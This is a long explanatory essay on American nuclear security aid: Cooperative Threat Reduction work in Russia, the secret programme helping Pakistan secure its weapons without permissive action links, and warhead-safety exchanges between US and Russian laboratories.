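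The first deliveries for securing warheads were bulletproof blankets to wrap around them in transit, secure canisters, and better railcars. Heather Wilson, writing in *The National Interest* in 1993, claimed that this list came largely from "cocktail party conversation with members of the Russian delegation". The choice was practical in any case, because Russia could accept blankets and canisters without letting any American near a warhead.

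The Pentagon said that CTR helped to move 1,000 to 1,500 warheads a year. American funding supported 45 train shipments in 2004, then stopped for about six months because Washington wanted more transparency about them. The trains carried deactivated warheads to storage or dismantlement sites. A warhead in storage could in principle return to service, so safe transport did not limit how many warheads Russia could keep.

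Storage sites were much harder to help secure, because Americans had to see a site before they could design its defences. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of perimeter fencing for Russian warhead sites. Russia's Defence Ministry said it would put up the fences itself but reportedly made little progress. The Pentagon also bought and tested alarm systems that it could not install, because the ministry would not let Americans inside any storage facility.

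The two governments agreed on limited access in February 2003, more than eleven years after Congress created the programme. Two years later Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin promised at a summit in Bratislava to speed up the work. Russia identified the remaining sites that needed upgrades, and the United States agreed to help at 15 of them. The Pentagon and the Energy Department reported that they had finished by the end of 2008.

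This part of the programme set no ceiling on Russian warheads, and its only arms limits were the general conditions in the law. The United States refused to pay for protection at operational sites, where Russian forces keep warheads for use. But a fence around a storage site protects a warhead equally well whether it is waiting to be dismantled or Russia intends to keep it for decades.

The Soviet Union had never kept a comprehensive inventory of its plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It had relied on guards, isolated sites and the Communist Party's control over their workers, and that control had disappeared. The US Energy Department identified 105 nuclear sites in Russia that might need help, 52 of them warhead storage sites. It estimated that the sites held about 600 tons of material, enough for around 41,000 warheads, and that more than four-fifths of it was in Russia's nuclear weapons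 complex.

The department first took quick measures to slow down a thief, such as hardened doors, new locks and barriers at the gates. It then designed more comprehensive systems for each site, which could include monitoring equipment, electronic access control and a central alarm station. In September 2007 it reported that it had completed upgrades in 193 buildings, nearly 90 per cent of those on its list. Part of this work grew out of informal contacts between American and Russian weapons laboratories. Scientists from these laboratories also worked on warhead safety under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX), a 1994 agreement.

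Material security falls between the other two types of aid. At Mayak, in the Urals, the United States paid for a storage building able to hold the material from 25,000 warheads. Russia's arms reductions would be more permanent if plutonium from old warheads went into the building and stayed there. American officials spent years trying to negotiate a transparency agreement so they could confirm that the material came from dismantled weapons. The building began to accept material in July 2006, but Woolf wrote in 2012 that the two governments still had no such agreement. Washington had also dropped plans for a second wing. Elsewhere in the weapons complex, security upgrades protected whatever material was there, including material that Russia could still use in weapons.

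### Certification and waivers

The Clinton administration certified Russia every year through the 1990s. It had doubts about whether Russia was obeying agreements on chemical and biological weapons, but it pointed to Russia's progress under START and President Boris Yeltsin's assurances that he would settle the other questions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003), critics said the administration had accepted Russian leaders' statements in place of evidence.

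The condition on reusing nuclear material was especially hard to check. The administration noted that Russia had agreed to sell the United States 500 tons of uranium from its weapons. Critics replied that this was only a small part of what the Soviet Union had produced. Washington did not know the total, so it could not know what was happening to the rest.

Members of Congress also argued about modernisation. Russia was producing a new land-based missile, the SS-27, and was reportedly still digging a huge underground military complex at Yamantau in the Urals. The administration replied that the SS-27 carried a single warhead, and that American negotiators had spent years encouraging Moscow to replace its large multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones. It called the Yamantau complex misplaced in an economic crisis but did not regard it as a threat. The law forbade only modernisation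 beyond "legitimate defense requirements", which it did not define.

The conditions sometimes had an effect. The administration withdrew its certification of Belarus for the 1998 budget year because of human rights abuses. Some members of the House wanted to make aid to Russia also depend on its war in Chechnya, its dealings with Cuba and Iran, and a planned sale of missiles to China. Two such amendments failed, by 220 votes to 202 and by 215 to 206. Opponents argued that about $400 million a year was too little to buy leverage over Russian foreign policy. Representative Ronald Dellums said using CTR this way "cuts off our nose to spite our face".

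George W. Bush judged the same information differently from Clinton and refused to certify Russia for the 2002 budget year. He did not want to end the programme, so he asked Congress for the power to waive the conditions. Congress approved a waiver on 24 July, and he signed it on 7 August. Kucia (2002) pointed out in *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction* that this left less than two months to spend the money before the budget year ended on 30 September. Digges (2002) reported for the environmental group Bellona that about a third of the programme depended on certification.

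The same problem returned on 1 October, and the programme continued on money left over from the previous year. The House wanted to renew the waiver for one year, and Lugar wanted it made permanent. He warned, in remarks quoted by the Arms Control Association, that without a permanent waiver the reductions under the Moscow Treaty could stop "for more than six months each year". Congress agreed on three years, 2003 to 2005, and required the president to explain each year why national security made the waiver necessary.

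Lugar's warning shows a weakness in attaching such conditions to this kind of aid. If Washington stopped paying because it doubted Russia's compliance with one agreement, it would also stop the destruction of missiles under another. Russian officials could see this, so the threat to withhold aid was not very convincing. Doubts about whether Russia had declared all its chemical weapons were a major reason for withholding certification, and Bush released the money while those doubts remained.

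Congress was tougher about chemical weapons. In the 2000 and 2001 budgets, it banned spending on a plant at Shchuch'ye to destroy Russian nerve agent. It then restored the money on condition that Russia gave a full account of its stockpile and committed at least $25 million a year of its own. These terms were more exact than anything in the 1991 law, but presidents needed repeated waivers of them too, through 2011.

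### Did the aid free Russian money for new weapons?

Representative Gerald Solomon made the main criticism in a House debate in 1996: "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money". Russia was building new missiles while the United States paid to scrap Russia's old ones. Representative Duncan Hunter asked in the same debate whether it made sense to subsidise Moscow by some $300 million. Donald Rumsfeld similarly said at his confirmation hearing as defence secretary in 2001 that Russia should not ask for more dismantlement money while it continued to build new weapons.

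Nunn replied that Russia received no cash. It got equipment and know-how for a specific purpose, and most of the money went to American contractors. This answers the charge that Russian generals might pocket the aid, but not Solomon's objection. Aid can still free a government to spend its own money on something else, if it would otherwise have paid for the same things itself.

The amount freed therefore depends on what Russia would have done without the aid. Let $C$ be what a job would have cost Russia using its own workers, and $p$ the share of the job that it would have done anyway. The money freed is

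$$F = p \times C$$

$p$ is 1 if Russia would have done the whole job without the aid, and 0 if it would have done none of it. The aid frees only what Russia would otherwise have spent, so when $p$ is 0 the aid frees nothing, however large it is.

Solomon's argument is strongest for destroying missiles. START obliged Russia to eliminate them, Russia had begun before the aid arrived, and the Clinton administration accepted that Russia could probably have finished alone. $p$ is therefore fairly close to 1 for many of these projects. Supporters also argued that Russia, if it had to choose, would keep modernising and leave its old missiles in place. If they were right, the aid freed little money and achieved much more than the auditors thought. Supporters could not fully claim both that Russia would have complied anyway and that the aid freed no Russian money.

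Even so, the sums were modest. By May 2003 the Pentagon had paid out $686 million to eliminate strategic weapons in Russia, or less than $70 million a year over a decade. All its CTR spending in Russia came to about $1.7 billion, or roughly $160 million a year. Those figures reflect what American contractors charged. Russian workers would have cost less, so the programme must have freed less money than the Pentagon spent. By comparison, the Pentagon said in 1996 that it spent about $8 billion a year on maintaining and operating its own strategic forces. The freed money would have meant more to Russia's government, which was short of cash in the 1990s, but it could have paid for only a small part of a modern nuclear force.

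The evidence suggests that Moscow would not have paid for warhead and material security itself, at least in the 1990s. The Defence Ministry was slow to put up fences it had received for free, so it probably would not have bought its own. The nuclear energy ministry fell behind on its share of the cost of Mayak, and Russian officials gave security projects a lower priority than American officials did. So $p$ was probably low, and the aid freed little money.

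The same facts could also mean that the Defence Ministry was guarding its secrets rather than neglecting its warheads. Once it had the money, it could have improved the sites without letting foreigners see them. Russia's finances recovered after 2000, and much of the American spending on storage sites came after the access agreement of 2003. The claim that Moscow would never have paid is therefore weaker for those later years, though waiting for Russia to act would have left the sites exposed for longer.

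Official audits cover only part of this dispute. The General Accounting Office reported in 1994 that the United States had not yet checked whether CTR aid was being used as intended. Audits had begun by 1995, but the office found that year that some scientists receiving American grants for peaceful research might still work at institutes that developed weapons. Critics took this as proof that the United States was supporting Russian weapons programmes. The State Department replied that the grants were meant to supplement the scientists' salaries so that they would not sell their knowledge abroad, and that it could be sure the grants did not pay for weapons work.

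Later audits mostly found waste and missing assurances. In 1999 auditors found that Washington lacked clear assurances about what Russia would put in the Mayak store, and that only about a third of the money for an Energy Department programme to employ weapons scientists had reached Russian institutes. In 2003 Congress heard that the Pentagon had spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, and that the plant stood idle because Russia had used the fuel to launch spacecraft. Hunter got Congress to require American managers on site. These failures differ from the one Solomon described. An auditor can check whether a railcar exists and carries warheads, but not what the Russian finance ministry would have done if nobody had supplied the railcar.

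Congress tried to limit the problem by restricting how CTR money could be spent. In the mid-1990s it stopped the money from going to housing for retired officers, environmental clean-up and the conversion of arms factories. The housing ban could hold up disarmament, because several of the new states had laws against demobilising a military unit before its officers had homes. For the 1998 budget year Congress also barred spending on weapons covered by START II, the planned successor to START, until Russia agreed to share the costs. Cost-sharing addresses the freed-money argument more directly than an audit, because it makes the recipient spend some of its own money on the same job.

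### How the work in Russia ended

The programme was already shrinking when Russia ended most of it. Much of the equipment was in place, and the Energy Department was shifting its spending from installing systems to maintaining them. The Obama administration asked for $311 million for the department's material security and border programmes in 2013, down from almost $570 million the year before. Woolf attributes most of the reduction to projects nearing completion.

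The umbrella agreement was the legal basis for the remaining work, and without it the United States could not award new contracts. Under the 1992 text Russia bore all liability for accidents, which Russian officials came to resent. They argued that American contractors should at least be liable for sabotage. In June 2006, days before the agreement ran out, the two governments extended it for seven years. The extension kept the old liability protection for existing projects and made some concessions to Russia on future ones.

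In October 2012 Moscow announced that it would not renew the agreement on the same terms. Russia was richer than in 1992 and no longer wanted to receive aid. When the agreement expired in June 2013, a narrower arrangement replaced it. The Pentagon stopped helping Russia's Defence Ministry to destroy missiles and chemical weapons, while the Energy Department could continue some work on nuclear material. Relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and in December Russian officials decided to end nearly all the remaining security work inside Russia from the new year.

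Outsiders know little about the condition of the American-funded systems in 2025 and 2026. The upgrades at warhead sites were complete by the end of 2008, so any original equipment still in use there is at least 17 years old, and some at material sites is older. Alarms and sensors need spare parts, trained operators and regular testing. The Energy Department paid for training and maintenance centres and helped write regulations so that Russia could do this alone. Russia has the money and expertise to maintain the systems and may have replaced many of them.

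Since 2014, the United States has had no regular way to check how well Russia guards its warhead storage sites. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, were never designed to test that security. They stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. No government has publicly confirmed the theft of a Russian warhead. That is reassuring, but poorly guarded sites could also have avoided theft by luck.

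## What did the United States give Pakistan, and what did it withhold?

American contractors eventually got limited access to Russian warhead sites, but no published account shows that any entered a Pakistani one. The aid programme in Pakistan was secret, and most of what outsiders know about it goes back to a story by David Sanger and William Broad in The New York Times on 18 November 2007. They reported that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million since 2001 to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. Their sources, mostly unnamed current and former officials, said Pakistan got training, fences and surveillance equipment, but not the permissive action links (PALs) that the United States puts in its own weapons. No published account mentions any limit on Pakistan's arsenal in return for the aid.

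### How the programme became known

The Times had known about the programme for more than three years but had held the story at the request of the Bush administration, which argued that publicity could damage the effort. By November 2007 Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, was losing his grip on power. The Times told the White House it was looking at the story again, and the White House withdrew its request. The USAF Counterproliferation Center's press digest, the *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007), reprinted the full article two days after publication.

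Other reporters had published much of this before The Times did. *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2007) lists an NBC report of February 2004 and a New Yorker article by Steve Coll two years later. Coll described offers of Kevlar blankets and high-grade fencing, and the administration's internal legal argument about going further. A week before the Times story, The Washington Post reported that the United States had sent intrusion detectors and ID systems worth tens of millions of dollars.

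The day after the Times published its story, a spokesperson for Pakistan's Foreign Office called it "distorted and exaggerated", according to *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. But he confirmed that the two countries were cooperating on "rudimentary training and ideas to strengthen security and surveillance", and that Pakistan had received equipment for tracing nuclear material. He called the equipment basic and said Pakistan needed it to stop smuggling through ports. He added that Pakistan's "red lines" kept its own control and safety procedures secure.

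Both governments acknowledged some cooperation, but the cost and most of the equipment list still depend on the accounts of unnamed American officials. The table compares their accounts and those of later researchers with the Foreign Office's reply.

| Reported help | Main source of the claim | Foreign Office reply, November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detection equipment | Unnamed US officials | Confirmed as basic equipment against smuggling |
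| Training of Pakistani personnel | Unnamed US officials | Confirmed as "rudimentary" |
| Fences, sensors, surveillance and ID systems | Unnamed US officials | Confirmed "ideas" on surveillance, not the hardware |
| Helicopters and night-vision goggles | Unnamed US officials | Not mentioned |
| A nuclear security training centre | Unnamed US officials | Not mentioned |
| A model for screening personnel | Researchers, from press and expert accounts | Not mentioned |
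| Help with PALs | NBC, from US and Pakistani sources | Not mentioned; Pakistan has denied receiving PALs |

### What Pakistan received

The programme followed the design of the American work in Russia and consisted mostly of what specialists call "guns, guards and gates". According to the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, the United States gave equipment to the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), the military body that runs Pakistan's nuclear forces, and the SPD decided where it went. The Americans did not know whether a detector bought to guard a warhead had gone to a warhead store, a laboratory or a warehouse.

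Sandia National Laboratories did most of the training. Lewis estimates that by 2010 it had trained about 200 Pakistanis, who then trained others at home. The two countries also planned a training centre in Pakistan. It was supposed to open in 2007, but American officials told the Times that it was far from finished, and Lewis found that it was still not operating three years later.

American experts also gave Pakistan a model for a personnel reliability programme, similar to the screening the United States uses for its own nuclear staff. Grotto and Hammer write in *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan*, a survey for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, that the programme included psychological tests and loyalty checks. It was one of the easier things to share because Pakistan could adopt it without showing any American a warhead.

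Some cooperation began before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Grotto and Hammer report that a "Liaison Committee" of American and Pakistani scientists met in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure command codes. By early 2004 a joint group, probably the same one, was meeting every two or three months. The participants reportedly included General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the SPD, and officials from the White House, the CIA and the American weapons laboratories. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, reportedly pressed Musharraf to dismiss intelligence officers suspected of links to the Taliban and to move warheads to safer places.

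The $100 million figure is approximate. The Times reported spending of slightly less than that, which was just under one per cent of the roughly $10 billion in known American aid to Pakistan since September 2001. Finlay and Rojansky, two Washington policy analysts writing in late 2009, counted more than $100 million between 2001 and 2007, but their total included work against nuclear smuggling. Lewis could not tell whether the press figure covered helicopters and other equipment that Washington also supplied openly.

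The $100 million in aid to Pakistan, spread over six years, came to less than $17 million a year. Congress appropriated about $830 million for storing Russian warheads alone. The objection that aid frees money for new weapons is weak in Pakistan's case because, even if the SPD would otherwise have bought every fence and sensor itself, the savings would have paid for very little of a nuclear arsenal.

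Washington tried to attach political conditions to its wider aid. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wanted access to Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who had sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A 2009 aid bill made some military assistance depend on Pakistan's action against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Finlay and Rojansky warned that similar conditions had achieved little in Russia. Neither demand concerned the size of Pakistan's arsenal, so the Pakistani case is a clearer example of security help without arms limits than the Russian programme, but it is a weaker example of help to a rival because Washington formally classed Pakistan as a "major non-NATO ally".

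### Why Washington kept its locks

American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the September 2001 attacks. The Times reported that atomic scientists generally favoured sharing, while the State Department and others ruled that it would be illegal. In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons, and helping to perfect them would have looked like accepting them.

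The legal case starts with Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the recognised nuclear powers promise not "in any way to assist" a non-nuclear-weapon state to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Pakistan first tested in 1998, so the treaty still classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however many warheads it has. Pakistan never joined the NPT, but the American promise still applies because it covers help to any non-nuclear-weapon state.

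It is less clear whether a lock counts as help to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" a weapon. A lock does not make a bomb explode, and Pakistan already had bombs. But a modern PAL is part of the warhead, so supplying one means supplying part of a nuclear weapon. A state might also be more willing to build or deploy weapons that it can control.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 adds a second restriction. It treats information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data", which officials may not pass to another government without special legal authority. How a PAL works in principle is public, but a working design, or useful advice on fitting one, would reveal something about the warhead.

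In practice, officials drew the line at equipment that has no use outside a nuclear weapon. A fence can protect a power station and a radiation detector can protect a port, so the United States could often supply both. PALs and environmental sensing devices (ESDs) are useful only in a weapon, and American experts could hardly have helped to fit an ESD without learning how Pakistan's missiles fly. Lewis confirms that the United States gave Pakistan neither PALs nor other safeguards for use inside the warhead.

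Some U.S. officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from permissive action links (PALs), the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use. The Clinton administration had refused to share PALs with China in the early 1990s partly for that reason. Other officials worried that such locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness.

Pakistan also had strong reasons to refuse. According to the Times, Pakistani officials suspected that an American device could contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. A recipient would find this very hard to rule out, because its engineers would have to examine every part of a device whose maker wanted to keep its workings secret, and failing to find a switch would not prove there wasn't one. The Soviet Union would have faced the same problem with an American lock in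 the 1960s.

Many in Pakistan's military also thought that the programme's real purpose was to find their weapons and, if necessary, disable them. American planning gave them some grounds for this. Concern about the arsenal reportedly led the Pentagon to draw up contingency plans for removing the weapons if Pakistan lost control of them (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*). A New Yorker article in November 2009 described a secret American team ready to enter Pakistan and secure weapon components if officers with Islamist sympathies staged a coup. The article would have given Pakistani generals good reason not to tell Americans where the components were.

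Musharraf said in an interview for a Times documentary, "We don't allow any foreign intrusion in our facilities." Pakistani officials often would not show the Americans how or where they used the donated equipment. A former official who worked on the programme told the Times that "you are never sure what you really accomplished."

### Did the law decide it?

According to the Times, the United States withheld PALs mainly because of the law, which was a real obstacle. But several facts suggest that a determined administration could have shared more.

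George Bunn, who helped to draft the NPT as a US government lawyer, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the treaty is unclear on such assistance, but he was "reasonably confident" that other American and international rules would prohibit it. He also thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, would never approve it.

The United States had already worked around similar restrictions with France. In the early 1970s, French scientists described their ideas for warheads, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track without handing over a design. Lewis cites this method, known as negative guidance or "20 questions", as evidence that "willful Administrations" had evaded the legal restrictions before.

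France is an imperfect precedent because the NPT's ban on assisting non-nuclear-weapon states did not cover it. France had tested a bomb in 1960, so it met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state even before it joined. The French case shows that Washington could work around its own secrecy rules, which also applied to Pakistan, but not that it could have ignored the treaty.

Article I of the treaty did not bar the United States from giving China locks for its nuclear weapons, because China had tested in 1964, but the Clinton administration refused to provide them. Concern about revealing designs was enough to stop that transfer, and it would probably have stopped a transfer to Pakistan even without the Article I restriction.

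The administration also interpreted the law flexibly when it wanted to. According to the Times, its legal analysis found that aiding Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme would break American and international law "even if it was just with protective gear". The United States then supplied protective gear for six years, presumably on the grounds that fences and night-vision goggles have other uses. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a much narrower ban than the original finding did.

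Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, rejected the secrecy argument. "Lawyers say it's classified," he told the Times. "That's nonsense." He thought any country that acquired nuclear weapons should get help to prevent unauthorised use, and he included Iran in his examples. His case is strongest on secrecy, because the US government can declassify its own information. It cannot change the NPT by itself, and looking careless about the treaty would have had drawbacks. Coll told the Columbia Journalism Review that some officials feared losing leverage over Iran, since their case against its nuclear programme rested on the same treaty.

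The law probably affected the kind of help Pakistan received more than whether it got American locks. It pushed officials towards equipment with ordinary uses and away from anything inside a warhead. Even if the lawyers had approved a transfer of locks, either side could have stopped it, since American weapons designers would have had to accept the risk to their secrets and Pakistan would have had to put a foreign device into the weapons it relied on against India.

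### Pakistan's own locks

Pakistan says it built its own coded locks without outside help. Kidwai has called them the "functional equivalent" of PALs, and Sanger nicknamed them "PakPALs".

Lewis doubts that Pakistan's devices are PALs in the American sense. Published descriptions say that Pakistan installs them when it makes the weapons and issues the codes shortly before use. He infers that a pilot or missile crew enters the code from the cockpit or the launcher, and that the weapons may also have ESDs. A code device like this is an important safeguard, but modern American PALs sit inside the warhead and resist tampering, and he sees no evidence that Pakistan's do. He thinks that Pakistani officials may use "PAL" loosely for a range of security features.

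Journalists disagree about how much American advice went into these devices. Lewis (2007), in the blog post *No PALs For Paks*, took the Times story as settling that the United States had not shared PAL technology. But Robert Windrem, who produced NBC's 2004 report, had written for MSNBC earlier that month that the United States secretly provided technology and training in 2003 so that Pakistani scientists could develop PALs. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that American and Pakistani sources had described "table top" discussions of how such locks work, and that a former senior CIA official had confirmed the help.

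These reports conflict less than they seem to. The Times wrote, without naming the countries, that the United States had in the past shared "ideas — but not technologies" about such safeguards. American experts could have explained the principles of a lock to Pakistanis while the government refused to supply one. Windrem thought the difference hardly mattered, because a country able to build a bomb can easily make a lock. He is probably right about a simple coded switch, but a lock that resists tampering is harder to make, and American laboratories took years to develop one.

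More detailed advice would have required Pakistan to discuss its own warheads. French experts apparently disclosed significant design information in their exchanges with the Americans. Lewis presumes that Pakistan's leaders were reluctant to share such information, or even to let their experts take part in such discussions.

### What did the help achieve?

Lewis concluded in 2010 that Pakistan's weapons were "largely safe and secure during peacetime", and that American help had succeeded "by most anecdotal measures". He had only anecdotal evidence. Pakistan did improve its nuclear security after 2001, but it is hard to say how much American help contributed.

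Pakistan made several of the most important changes itself. Musharraf began to reorganise nuclear security after he took power in a coup in 1999. His government created a National Command Authority to control the arsenal, with the SPD to run it day to day, and the SPD acquired a security force of about 10,000. Pakistan also kept its weapons in pieces, with the nuclear cores apart from the rest. A US Defense Department report described this practice in 2001, so the American programme cannot have introduced it. The exposure of Khan's smuggling network embarrassed the government around the world and gave it a further reason to tighten its controls.

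Khan's case also shows the limits of fences, because he ran the laboratory that bore his name. Better screening and accurate records of nuclear material are more useful against an insider like him, and the American programme offered help with both. But American experts had particularly little access to the laboratories that enriched uranium, so they could not judge whether anyone used the tracking equipment there. John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director at the time of Khan's downfall, was equally confident that Pakistan took security very seriously and that "someone in Pakistan is very intent on getting their hands on" its nuclear material.

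Militants have also attacked sites close to the nuclear programme. In 2008 suicide bombers struck the gates of a munitions complex at Wah, which experts suspect of helping to make warheads. In 2009 gunmen attacked the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi. Finlay and Rojansky saw the violence as a sign that nuclear sites at Wah and elsewhere were vulnerable to a large assault. Lewis answered that bombing a factory gate is very different from penetrating a heavily guarded store, and that it was unclear whether the attackers knew of a nuclear connection. He worried more about a crisis with India, when Pakistan might assemble its weapons and send them into the field under relatively junior commanders. American fences around a storage site would not protect weapons in the field.

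American officials' public judgements of Pakistan's nuclear security have varied a lot. In November 2007 Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw no sign that the weapons were in jeopardy, and two intelligence assessments that month reached the same conclusion. Concern grew as Pakistan introduced short-range battlefield nuclear weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency later reported that Pakistan was taking steps to improve its nuclear security, and Kristensen and colleagues note that the agency has not publicly expressed concern since. But in October 2022 President Joe Biden called Pakistan "one of the most dangerous nations in the world" and complained of a lack of "cohesion" in its nuclear control. Pakistan quickly rejected the remark.

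Without access to the sites, outsiders cannot check whether the alarms work, whether screening catches disloyal staff, or whether Pakistan's locks would stop a determined insider. They have to rely on Pakistan's assurances, satellite images and the absence of any known theft. Pakistan's secrecy is meant to protect its weapons from India, which could destroy any it found.

### A larger arsenal

The American programme did not try to stop Pakistan from building more weapons, and Pakistan built many more. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that Pakistan would have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020. Kristensen and Norris (2015), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated 110 to 130, compared with 90 to 110 in 2011. Kristensen, Norris and Diamond (2018), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated 140 to 150, almost twice the upper end of the 1999 projection, with two years still to go before 2020.

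The estimate reached about 170 in 2023 and has stayed there. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gave the same number for January 2026, according to The Tribune's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* (2026), and expects the arsenal to grow over the next decade. Kristensen and colleagues think it could reach about 200 by the late 2020s, though growth might level off if India does not expand its own forces significantly. These numbers are uncertain because Pakistan has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. At the start of 2024, it had enough nuclear material in theory for more than 300 warheads, but it probably keeps some in reserve and has too few launchers for that many.

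Nothing suggests that American security aid caused this growth. Pakistan says it builds weapons to deter India, and Kidwai has said its battlefield weapons are a response to a supposed Indian plan for quick conventional attacks. The aid was also too small to pay for much of the expansion. The United States has used other tools against Pakistani weapons that worry it. EurAsian Times' *Pakistan Ramps Up Nuclear Delivery Platforms & Fissile Stockpile After India Clash* (2026), an opinion article, recounts that in December 2024 the United States sanctioned the state body that develops Pakistan's long-range missiles. The State Department feared that Pakistan might eventually build missiles that could reach the United States.

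In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI considers likely to have nuclear-related roles, according to Business Today's *India expands nuclear edge over Pakistan; China races ahead in warhead buildup* (2026). Repair contracts issued afterwards show damage at several air bases, including Sargodha, which Kristensen and colleagues had assessed as having a nuclear role. Local videos also suggested an explosion at the nearby Kirana Hills, a site long associated with the nuclear programme, with underground entrances that might be used to handle weapons. India's air force denied aiming at it, and the explosion does not appear to have injured anyone or damaged anything.

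SIPRI judged that both sides took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. Neither government reported damage to a nuclear weapon or the loss of one, but this is weak evidence of how well the American equipment worked, because it was meant to stop thieves and insiders rather than missiles. On 10 May Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority. The defence minister first played down the meeting, then said it had never happened.

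## Why could scientists share more with Russia than with China?

By 2000, American and Russian weapons engineers were discussing how to take warheads apart safely. China's weapons scientists wanted similar contacts with the American laboratories but got much less. The American and Russian engineers had known each other for six years when their governments signed a warhead safety agreement, and the Soviet collapse had made the work urgent for both countries. American officials kept the laboratories' programme with China away from warheads, and accusations of espionage ended it in 1999.

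Jeffrey Ding's study of safety assistance attributes the difference mainly to the complexity of the technology and how well the scientists already worked together. The two cases fit several other explanations nearly as well.

### From a shared test to a warhead agreement

In 1988, American scientists measured the size of a Soviet nuclear test at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The two governments arranged this Joint Verification Experiment to try out ways of checking treaty limits on tests. Each side had to let the other bring instruments close to a nuclear device without revealing how the device worked.

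One American method estimated the size of an explosion from the speed of its shock wave, using a cable buried nearby. Soviet scientists worried that the cable would also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed something about their device, and at first they could hardly explain the problem without disclosing what they wanted to hide. Then the scientists realised that the measurement did not need the high-frequency part of the signal, so they could filter it out. Evgeny Avrorin, of the weapons institute at Snezhinsk, tells this story in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), a collection of participants' recollections. He thought the trust this cooperation created mattered more than the measurements.

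The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites in February 1992. That December, Russian experts at Los Alamos asked for a private discussion about dismantling warheads. They said the work was going to plan but that some cooperation might help. Paul White of Los Alamos passed this to officials in Washington, who were slow to answer.

Sandia set aside $1 million from its own weapons budget for joint work with the Russians, and the State Department approved a series of seminars. In July 1993 six Americans met about thirty Russians in Ekaterinburg. They planned workshops on risk assessment and transport, and agreed that they needed a glossary. Even the name of the subject was awkward to translate, because the Russian word *bezopasnost* means both safety and security.

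By the end of September the laboratories had started 40 projects worth $500,000 in total, an average of $12,500 each. Several hundred Russian specialists had taken part in the contacts. Projects this small gave officials little to object to, and they let each side find out which subjects the other would refuse to discuss.

The formal negotiations then went quickly. Russia produced a draft in October 1993, and after only three short rounds of talks in 1994, the two energy ministers signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) agreement in Moscow on 16 December. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* lists the agreement's full title, which describes an exchange of "technical information" about warhead safety and security. The agreement put no limit on either country's arsenal.

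### What WSSX allowed

Both sides still limited what their scientists could share. Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, told the weapons designer Arkady Brish that he could lecture in the United States about general approaches but not details. The Americans preferred subjects that would not raise classification questions. Of the three working groups, the one on storage and transport handled the least sensitive material and progressed fastest.

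The United States and Russia found it harder to cooperate on dismantling warheads. They held only one workshop on doing it safely, at Sarov in June 2000, and White thinks the sensitivity of the subject may be the reason. Engineers from Livermore presented a way to dissolve high explosive that had stuck to other parts of a warhead. Advice like this isn't in public handbooks on the principles of nuclear safety, and the Russian specialists replied that the United States had "given us a gift".

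Much of what weapons engineers know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. In December 1995 an American official asked Lev Ryabev, Mikhailov's deputy, what worried him most about looking after Russia's warheads without nuclear tests, and he answered, "People." Small changes would build up in the weapons over the years, and engineers who had never designed or tested one might not recognise which changes were dangerous.

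If experienced engineers find it hard to teach this judgement to younger colleagues, teaching it to foreigners is harder still. Governments can publish a principle without meeting, but helping another country with a complicated device usually requires people from both countries to spend a long time together. They have to talk usefully without revealing secrets, as Soviet and American scientists had learned to do in 1988.

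### TOBOS, a monitoring system built by its owner

The TOBOS project is the clearest example of how WSSX could help with something complicated. The Russian acronym stands for "technologies for ensuring the safety of dangerous systems". Sandia gave a 2004 conference paper the more direct English title *Safety and security technologies for Russian warheads (TOBOS) draft*.

The project began with a Russian system for monitoring a warhead inside its closed container. Russian weapons institutes and commercial companies designed it. Sandia had separately developed a system for the same purpose. The Moscow institute VNIIA, Sandia's Russian counterpart, tested the American system while Sandia tested the Russian one. Both worked and did much the same job.

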